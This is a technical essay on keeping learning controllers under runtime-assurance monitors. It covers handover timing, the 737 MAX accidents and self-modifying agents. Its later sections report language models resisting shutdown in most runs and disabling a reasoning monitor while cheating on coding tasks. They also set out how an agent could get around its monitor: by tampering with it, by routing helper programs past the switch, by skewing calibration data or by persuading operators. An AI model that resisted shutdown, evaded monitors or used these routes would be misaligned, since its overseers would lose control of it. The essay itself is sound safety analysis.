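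Giving each component its own switch is not enough either. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a small rover. One component chooses destinations and another steers. When the battery runs low, the first component's safety controller sends the rover back to the last power station. The verified steering controller guarantees that the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out, but the unverified one does not.

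Suppose the rover leaves the station with 100 units of charge and turns back with 50 left. If the unverified controller is still steering and takes a route that needs 60 units, the rover is stranded even though the first switch worked correctly. Both components therefore have to switch together.

Overrides can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. If separate monitors deal with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid the ground but breach the geofence. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

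### A command that arrives in time and is strong enough

Suppose the car's monitor still checks every 0.1 seconds, but a handover takes another 0.5 seconds because the safety controller has to start up. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates for 0.6 seconds after the last check it passed. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 12.5 m in that time, reaches 21.8 m/s, and then needs 47.5 m to stop. The threshold therefore has to rise from 43.2 m to 60.1 m. If the engineers left it at 43.2 m, the car would cross the line at 13 m/s.

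Part of the loss is avoidable. If the switch cuts off the complex controller at once, the car coasts while the safety controller starts.

| Speed | Instant handover | 0.5 s handover, car coasts | 0.5 s handover, complex controller still acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.6 m | 16.8 m | 20.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 43.2 m | 53.4 m | 60.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 94.8 m | 110.0 m | 119.7 m |

An inverted pendulum does not have this option, since it falls while nothing controls it. In the standard Simplex design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the safety controller computes its response continuously, so a command is ready when the monitor switches to it. SOTER's monitor runs once per period and checks whether any controller could take the system out of the safe region within two periods, because one period may pass before the next check and another before the safety controller acts. With a period of 0.1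 seconds, the car's threshold would be 46.5 m.

A safety controller can have full control of an actuator and still be unable to prevent a bad outcome. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues apply Simplex to an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The safety controller can only stop the pump; it cannot remove insulin already in the body. A state therefore counts as recoverable only if the patient's blood glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L, the bottom of the safe range, with the pump off from then on. The monitor has to test each dose before delivery, because stopping the pump after a low reading would be too late.

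A handover can also be too abrupt. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) cite a pacemaker whose two controllers set heart rates of 65 and 120 beats a minute, so a sudden switch could make the patient dizzy. They propose blending the two controllers' commands, with weights that a learning algorithm adjusts. With blending, a model car left its track 60 percent fewer times than with the neural network driving alone. They recommend blending only for systems that can tolerate some violations of their limits.

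The example car shows why that restriction exists. If the safety controller commands full braking with 80 percent of the weight and the complex controller commands full acceleration with the other 20 percent, the car decelerates at only 3.4 m/s² and needs 59 m to stop from 20 m/s.

### Handing control back

According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues, the original Simplex disabled the complex controller after a single unrecoverable command and kept it disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. Under that rule, an agent could approach the limit only once. But if a gust of wind caused a patrol drone's complex controller to be disabled in the first minute, the drone would fly badly for the rest of the mission. Later designs return control automatically, though their rules for doing so differ.

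| Design | When the complex controller regains control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | When a person re-enables it | Wastes capability and needs a person |
| Unlatched switching | As soon as the trigger condition clears | Rapid alternation |
| Auto GCAS | When the aircraft is on a collision-free course | Nothing prevents an immediate second dive |
| SOTER | In an inner region from which any controller stays safe for two periods | Cautious, and the programmer has to choose the region |
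| Neural Simplex, by distance | When the system is a set distance from the switching boundary | Hard to satisfy in tight spaces |
| Neural Simplex, by simulation | When the complex controller triggers no override in a short simulation | Relies on predicting the complex controller |

Phan, Grosu and colleagues used the distance rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed the monitor takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, which covers the braking distance, a safety gap and a sensor allowance. To regain control, the neural network needs that distance plus five control steps at top speed:

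0.41 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.81 m.

The monitor took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs, the safety controller drove for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds, while the system retrained the network.

The artificial pancreas uses the simulation rule. This rule takes account of how the particular controller behaves, so it is less conservative than one that allows for every possible controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues stress that the return rule does not affect safety, since the monitor keeps checking afterwards. An agent that behaved well in the simulation and badly in reality, as the evolution strategy did in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, would regain control sooner than it should. It would then approach the limit more often, but it still could not cross it if the other conditions hold.

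Automatic return also requires the safety controller to get the system out of the danger zone as well as keep it safe. Suppose the example car has stopped 8 cm from the line. An unlatched monitor would return control to the agent immediately, because a car at rest needs only 2.4 cm, and an agent that was trying to reach the wall could creep forward again. A monitor that required a metre of clearance would never return control, because the car's safety controller can only brake. Desai and colleagues therefore require a safety controller that always brings the system into the inner region eventually. The rover's safety controller stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives it until it has enough room.

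The Simplex proof holds however many times the system approaches the limit, but real components wear out. The car that chattered at its speed limit triggered three handovers every 0.8 seconds, or 13,500 an hour. If one handover in a million fails (an illustrative figure), that car would have a failure every 74 hours on average. At one handover an hour, the average would be 114 years. A sensible compromise would return control automatically after the first few overrides, then keep the safety controller in charge until someone finds out why the overrides happened.

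### When the override is wrong

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed their noses down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that the aircraft's new engines tended to raise the nose when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was already high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.

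On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records four automatic nose-down commands. During the first, which lasted nine seconds, the captain pulled back with more than 90 pounds of force. The third had no effect because the crew had apparently already used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor.

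Those switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer while the aircraft's nose was still tending down. About half a minute before impact, the electric control was working again, which the NTSB considers consistent with the switches being back on. The fourth command came five seconds after the pilots last used that control. The pilots pulled with up to 110 pounds of force but could not stop the dive.

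MCAS had its own, bad rule for resuming control. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that the pilots reset the function whenever they used their electric trim switches. If the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS issued another command. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so several commands together could move it further than the pilots could counter with the control column. On Lion Air flight 610, the first of the two crashes, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few activations.

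The pilots formally had the last word, but an off switch gives people authority only if they can work out in time that they need it. The crew of the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft met the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognize it and respond promptly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. On the real flights, that fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude.

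MCAS was designed to improve the aircraft's handling. It was not a runtime-assurance system, because it did not guard an unverified controller or maintain a proven safe set. The ASTM standard would have required a consistency check on its inputs, and comparing the two sensors would have revealed differences of about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one. But like a runtime-assurance system, MCAS automatically commanded a powerful actuator based on an estimate of the aircraft's state. The accidents are good evidence that a system with this authority can kill people when its estimate is wrong, but they don't show how often a properly built safety monitor would fail in this way.

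Boeing's corrections, as the FAA lists them, include the following:

- MCAS compares both sensors, to prevent a faulty one from activating it.
- It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough control to overrule it.
- A separate monitor detects and shuts down wrong stabilizer commands from the flight computers.

A Simplex system should not copy the first and third of these unchanged. MCAS can safely stay off when its sensors disagree, because the pilots can fly without it. A Simplex monitor that stayed off would leave the unverified complex controller in charge, and an agent that could interfere with one sensor could disable its own monitor. The monitor should assume the more dangerous reading is correct or hand control to the safety controller, provided that the safety controller's action is safe whichever sensor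 is right. A limit that lets the pilots overrule MCAS would, in Simplex, let the complex controller overrule the safety controller.

### People who can switch the monitor off

In most real systems, a person has authority over the automatic override. An F-16 pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, turn the system off, or choose between a normal mode and a minimum mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch was important in winning the pilots' trust, and the MCAS accidents show why people want one.

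False alarms give people a reason to turn the system off. In a psychological study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. This is only one pilot's opinion, but the developers took the problem seriously. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from various angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to define a nuisance recovery as one that begins with more than 1.5 seconds to spare.

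Keeping the monitor off for even a small fraction of the time can undo much of what engineers gained by making it reliable. In the earlier illustration, a reliable monitor reduced the rate of harm from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ an hour. If people keep the monitor off for 1 percent of the time, the rate rises to about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher. This estimate assumes that the controller misbehaves no more often when the monitor is off, but a controller that can detect the difference might well misbehave more.

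Designers also disable overrides in some conditions. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exceptions make sense for a pilot who wants to survive. But an optimizing agent may learn to enter these states, where oversight is less restrictive, if they offer more reward. If the agent also controls the signal that indicates the aircraft is landing, it can suspend the override at any time.

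An agent that works close to the threshold will cause many overrides, and most will look unnecessary. Because the threshold is set for the worst possible command, an operator who reviews the recordings will usually find that the car would have stopped in time anyway. Some operators might respond by loosening the threshold, as the pilot's remark suggests, but this is less certain.

How an agent's advice would affect operators is conjecture. The off-switch game concerns whether a robot will let people switch it off, whereas here the agent might persuade people to switch off the monitor. It could do this without lying. If operators asked a planner about delays, it could accurately report that overrides had added 12 percent to journey times and that no override had been followed by a crash, although a lack of crashes is also what one would expect if the monitor were working. An agent trained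 to shorten journeys, or to give advice that operators rate highly, could learn to offer such reports without planning to weaken the monitor. The Auto GCAS evidence does not bear on this, because the pilots were reacting to a fixed algorithm that gave no advice.

Designers can reduce the pressure to disable a monitor without removing its off switch. Auto GCAS's minimum mode, for example, gives pilots an alternative to turning off all protection. When an optimizing agent controls the machine, the operator on duty could be allowed to stop the machine but not to run it without the monitor. Changing the monitor's threshold could require approval from someone who does not rely on the agent's account of the delays.

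## Whether the safety fallback survives self-modification

The sixth condition of the Simplex proof is that the plant model F, the constraint set C, the recoverable set R and the assurance components do not change. A controller that learns, writes software or advises its operators can cause changes itself, and the proof shows which ones matter.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | What fails in the proof |
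|---|---|
| The agent changes only itself | Nothing, if the other five conditions still hold |
| The agent changes the monitor, the switch or the safety controller | The induction step, because the next state may lie outside R |
| The agent builds a successor or tool that acts outside the switch | The prediction F(x, u), because *u* is no longer the only command |
| The agent supplies the data or advice from which others reset the limits | The match between the proof and the world, because F, C or R may now be wrong |

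The proof covers any command the monitored controller might send, so it still holds if that controller gets new weights or a new planner, or is replaced entirely. Neural Simplex, the design that Phan and colleagues tested on a rover and an artificial pancreas, relies on this. After an override, while the safety controller is in charge, a training program adjusts the neural network. At each step the program computes what the network would have done, simulates the result and scores it. For the rover, a command that would trigger an override scores −20,000 and reaching the target scores 10,000. The training changes only the network, and the monitor and safety controller stay as certified.

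Phan and colleagues then ran the rover's network without the monitor from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The pancreas network, which they had deliberately undertrained, proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 updates.

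Designers disagree about which commands the network should learn from. In a pendulum test by Phan and colleagues, networks trained on the safety controller's substitute commands later proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, while networks trained on their own commands, with a penalty for unrecoverable ones, never did. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) prefers to retrain on the safety controller's commands because this requires no simulation. The choice affects how often the safety controller steps in, but not whether the plant stays safe.

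The training program needs tight limits on what it can write to. It penalizes commands that meet the monitor's switching condition, so loosening that condition would raise the score just as better driving would. If the program can alter the monitor's settings as well as the network's weights, retraining can end up loosening the condition instead of improving the driving.

If the agent in the example car changes the monitor's braking figure from 5 to 6 m/s², the threshold at 20 m/s falls from 43.2 m to 36.4 m, and in the worst case the car crosses the line at 8 m/s. If the agent instead leaves the monitor unchanged but makes the safety controller brake at a comfortable 2.5 m/s², the handover comes at the right moment, but the car crosses the line at 14 m/s.

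Tightening the monitor needs no new proof, although loosening it does. If the new version accepts only commands that lead into a smaller set inside R, every accepted command still leads into R, and the old safety controller still keeps the car there.

Even a correct new proof may not be enough, because an induction also needs a safe starting state. Suppose engineers verify a gentler safety controller that brakes at 4 m/s², and a matching monitor, and install both while the car is moving at 20 m/s, 42 m from a line it must not cross. The old controller could have stopped the car in 40 m, but the new one needs 50 m, so the car crosses the line even though both proofs are correct. An update to the assurance components therefore has to wait until the system is in the new version's recoverable set, which for a car is easiest to arrange when it is parked.

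An agent can also leave the assurance components alone and work around them. For example, a drone's planner might write a small program that keeps adjusting the motors through a maintenance connection. After a handover, the switch ignores the planner, but the program keeps running. It can interfere with the fallback if its commands bypass the switch. If they pass through the switch, the program is just another part of the complex controller and is ignored too. If the planner instead installs its software on a second drone that has no monitor, the first drone's guarantee still holds but does not cover the second.

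When people or trusted software reset the limits, the agent may influence the new values without editing them itself. Suppose engineers update the car's braking figure every month to the lowest deceleration recorded in a full-braking stop. The agent chooses the routes, and training for speed has taught it to favour dry main roads, where the brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s². The engineers enter 6 m/s² in good faith. The first time the car has to stop on a surface that allows only 5 m/s², it can cross the line at 8 m/s, just as it could if the agent had edited the monitor.

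Every record in this example is accurate, so checking the logs for tampering would find nothing. Filters that loosen as data accumulate inherently have this weakness if the agent chooses their data. A better source for the braking figure is a test the engineers run themselves, on the worst surface the car might drive on.

### Goal preservation

Whether an agent would make any of the three harmful changes depends on its objective. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. He argued that almost all of them will also protect their utility functions, the formulas by which they rank outcomes, because a system judges a proposed new goal by its present one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a restatement,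 gives the example of a chess robot that would resist learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The restatement allows for exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for modifying its goals, or a defeated military system that accepts a partial change to avoid destruction.

An agent that preserves its goal when it modifies itself will not necessarily preserve the monitor, because Simplex systems usually keep the safety limits outside the agent's objective by design. A patrol drone scored on waypoints and time would preserve those goals. If the monitor slows it down, the drone's reason for protecting its goals is also a reason not to preserve the monitor.

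Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use next. The agents differ in how they value the future:

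- A hedonistic agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores them with its present utility function, but predicts them as if its present policy would stay in charge.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a modified policy would act differently.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Making this change is the hedonistic agent's best action, because with a discount factor of 0.99 it secures a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which good chess could not exceed. The ignorant agent is indifferent because its forecast is the same either way, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent declines because its modified self would have no reason to win at chess.

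Under the theorem for realistic agents, if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier result of this kind for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues also cover agents that break ties arbitrarily. They assume that the agent knows what its modifications will do, which is optimistic for a system that edits its own code by trial and error. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in their model, because a learning rule is a fixed policy that maps each history to an action.

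Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's modifications safe, but only by the standard of the original utility function. If that function gives no weight to the monitor, an agent can preserve the function perfectly and still remove the monitor. The theorem also does not rule out the agent corrupting the information that its utility function takes as input. In the chess example, it might alter the program that reports who won. If the designers made a mistake in the original function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

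Philosophers have questioned whether an agent will do something just because it is useful for the agent's goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal does not in itself count as failing to take a required means to a goal the agent has. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Neither point offers much reassurance that an agent will leave its monitor running. An agent that disables its monitor keeps the same goal throughout, so the timing problem does not arise. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the expected return already defines what promotes its objective.

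*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a more practical objection. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so it will not necessarily avoid shutdown just because doing so serves one of them. Predicting that it will requires premises about what all its goals are and how much each one weighs. This is a fair criticism of predictions about general-purpose AI systems. The missing premises are easier to supply for a drone controller, because its designers wrote the reward formula and know that it contains only waypoints and time.

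Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations that an agent did not encounter in training, which could include its first opportunity to disable a monitor. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Under this assumption, most of those functions favour staying on over shutting down in some new situations. Thorstad replies that trained networks generalize. Just as someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal each kind of pet, a model that has learned to comply with shutdown requests will probably comply with unfamiliar ones. But this reply depends on the training data, which for a language model includes many examples of people asking for things to stop and for a motor controller may include nothing comparable.

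Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have given mixed results. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models with strengthened instructions and found that resistance disappeared when the instructions also explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results are far too weak to show that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, but does not contest that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations.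 A Simplex designer has to worry about these less extreme cases too, because one is enough to defeat a monitor that the agent can reach.

### Successors without an off switch

Designers could try to build an agent that has no reason to resist the safety fallback. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined the simplest version of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent shut down when someone presses the button and pursue its normal goal otherwise, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only successors that obey shutdown commands.

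A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If the reward is lower than what the agent expects from carrying on, it gains by blocking the button. If the reward is higher, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of Armstrong's compensation method, known as utility indifference. For each action *a*, the designers add a correction to the agent's utility in the case where someone presses the button:

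correction(a) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does).

Whatever it does, the agent then expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up anything to influence the button. Soares and colleagues prove that until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody ever will.

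That is also why it fails to pass the off switch on. In their example, the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and can include a function that stops the machines when someone presses a button. Suppose that if nobody presses the button, the project is worth 100 without the stop function and 99 with it, because writing the function takes time. If someone does press it, the project is worth 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they carry on.

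| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses | Correction | Corrected total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the stop function | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without it | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function, however large the damage, because the correction compensates it in full, while including the function would lose it one unit. Without the correction, and with a 1 percent chance that someone presses the button, including the function would be worth 98 units and omitting it 89. But an agent without the correction would lose 99 units if someone pressed the button, so it would have a reason to prevent the press.

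Utility indifference can also give the agent a reason to have the button pressed when it loses a bet. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets 10 or nothing. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands on the losing side. The button then stays unpressed only if the agent wins, so the agent values its prospects at 10 instead of 5. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version of the method avoids the problem with successors but leads the agent to take bad gambles.

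A complex controller that is merely indifferent to its monitor therefore offers no protection against the third kind of change. If routing a helper program's commands through the switch takes a millisecond longer than sending them directly, the controller will send them directly, because it gains nothing from extending the monitor's reach. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into extending it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its off switch above all else might waste valuable resources checking it again and again.

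### When removing the filter pays

Shulman (2010) observes in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI system less likely to win a conflict has less motive to start one, because its choice depends on how the expected utility of aggression compares with that of cooperation. The same comparison applies to a safety filter.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step with the filter in place and would earn 1.2 without it. The discount factor is 0.99. An attempt to remove the filter costs one step's reward and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the operators take the agent out of service and it earns nothing more. Leaving the filter alone is worth

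1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

After a successful attempt the agent earns 1.2 per step, which is worth 120, but this starts one step late. An attempt is therefore worth

p × 0.99 × 120 = 118.8p.

The agent gains by trying only if 118.8p is more than 100, which means that *p* must exceed about 0.84. If removal brings no extra reward, an attempt is worth at most 99 and the agent never tries. In general, for a discount factor γ and a proportional gain *g*, the chance of success has to exceed

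1/(γ(1 + g)).

The result depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. The last column of the table assumes that the agent loses only that step and then continues with the filter as before.

| Extra reward without the filter | Chance of success needed if failure ends all reward | Chance needed if failure costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never tries | Never tries |
| 1 percent | Never tries | Never tries |
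| 5 percent | 96 percent | 20 percent |
| 20 percent | 84 percent | 5 percent |
| 100 percent | 51 percent | 1 percent |
| 900 percent | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |

If a system blocks an agent's attempt to interfere with the monitor and then automatically returns control to the agent, the agent belongs in the last column. The original Simplex rule required a person to re-enable the complex controller after an override. That would be too strict for ordinary overrides, but it suits attempts to interfere with the monitor.

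A short planning horizon also protects the filter. If removing the filter would raise later rewards by 20 percent, an agent with a discount factor below 0.83 never tries, because the gain does not make up for the reward lost in the step spent removing it. This protection disappears if the agent can remove the filter without losing any reward.

The model treats *p* as known, but a planning agent acts on its own estimate. An agent that wrongly puts its chances at 90 percent will try. It will probably fail, but the engineers are depending entirely on the filter's defences. A trained agent does not need an estimate, because training reinforces whatever works, so the relevant *p* is the success rate of the best method training can find. For a repeatable software flaw, that could be close to 1.

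### Making removal infeasible

Designers can lower *p* or lower the gain. To lower *p*, they have to block every harmful kind of change. Hardware separation keeps the agent from accessing the monitor, the switch and the safety controller. To guard against successors, designers must also prevent the agent from starting any program or commanding any machine whose effects bypass the switch. Whoever resets the limits needs evidence not selected by the agent.

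A *p* just under 0.84 would not be reassuring, because 0.84 is only the point at which a well-informed agent starts to try. Agents can misjudge their chances, and the gain may be larger than the designers assumed. The chance of success has to be low enough that the system would remain acceptably safe even if the agent did try.

Soares and colleagues object to relying on barriers at all. They consider it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its makers but is blocked from doing so, because a sufficiently capable one may find a way that nobody foresaw. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. The objection is strongest for an agent that can write software and talk to people, since it has many possible ways around a barrier. It is weaker for a motor controller on its own chip, whose only output is a number between two limits, because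 engineers can list the ways around the barrier and block them.

### Making removal unprofitable

An agent can gain reward by removing its filter for two reasons. The first is that an overcautious filter blocks safe actions, which loses the agent reward without making it safer. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent behind a perfect filter can earn as much as any always-safe policy, so improving the filter removes this part of the gain.

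The remaining factor is the reward for dangerous behaviour, which shrinks if the agent's reward reflects the danger. Suppose that without the filter, the agent in the model has a 1 in 500 chance per step of a crash that ends all its reward. An attempt to remove the filter is then worth only 99.2, even if it is sure to succeed, so the agent does better by leaving the filter alone. This works for crashes that stop the agent itself, but not for a car that makes other drivers brake, unless the designers also include that harm in the reward formula.

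Designers could also make the reward depend directly on the filter, for instance by giving no reward while the filter is off. Trusted equipment would have to measure whether the filter is on, because otherwise the agent could remove it and falsify the signal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this kind of tampering.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the agent's objective itself. The method first lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent them in a way that carries one. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused correction, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

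Suppose a robot can walk straight to its target and risk a shutdown request on the way, or first detour to disable the request signal. Walking straight there is worth 10 if the robot refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them. The detour is worth 9. An ordinary agent that has to accept requests takes the detour. Under Hudson's method, walking straight there and accepting requests scores 10 plus the bonus, so it is the best option. The reward covers only the current action, so protecting its old goal gains the agent nothing later.

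Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it revealed an intention to cheat. When told they could disable this monitor, the models did so in 73 percent of cases without the transformed goal and 1 percent with it. They still cheated about as often with the transformed goal, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. A Simplex designer would hope for this result, in which the agent still proposes bad actions but leaves the monitor alone.

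The method can be extended to successors by penalizing any action that creates an agent without the same property, but this assumes that the designers know which actions those are. Hudson suggests that, for now, training a neural network on an unsuitable goal could serve as a rough definition, but that definition would miss a short script that sends commands to a motor. The method also requires interference with corrections to have at least a small downside for the agent, because it gives the agent no reason to avoid interference that has none. Letting the agent refuse corrections without penalty is hard to reconcile with Simplex, since a monitor on a real machine cannot let the complex controller turn down an override. The agent would have to learn in a simulator what refusal is worth.

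Other ways of removing the incentive reduce performance. Thorstad discusses a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to avoid being shut down. Such an agent chooses at random between run lengths and does its best within each. If a short run would yield 1 coin and a long one 100, it collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Thorstad doubts that this loss is justified when there is so little evidence for the danger.

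All these methods require designers to know and control what the agent optimizes, which Simplex was meant to make unnecessary. The methods must also keep working as the agent changes. Goal preservation helps if the agent is of the realistic kind and its original objective already gives it a reason to keep the filter. But retraining, the one change that leaves the Simplex proof intact, can alter what the agent optimizes. Engineers who rely on the agent having no incentive to remove the filter would therefore have to check that incentive again after every retraining. They would not need this check for a monitor that the agent cannot reach, because that protection does not depend on what the agent optimizes.
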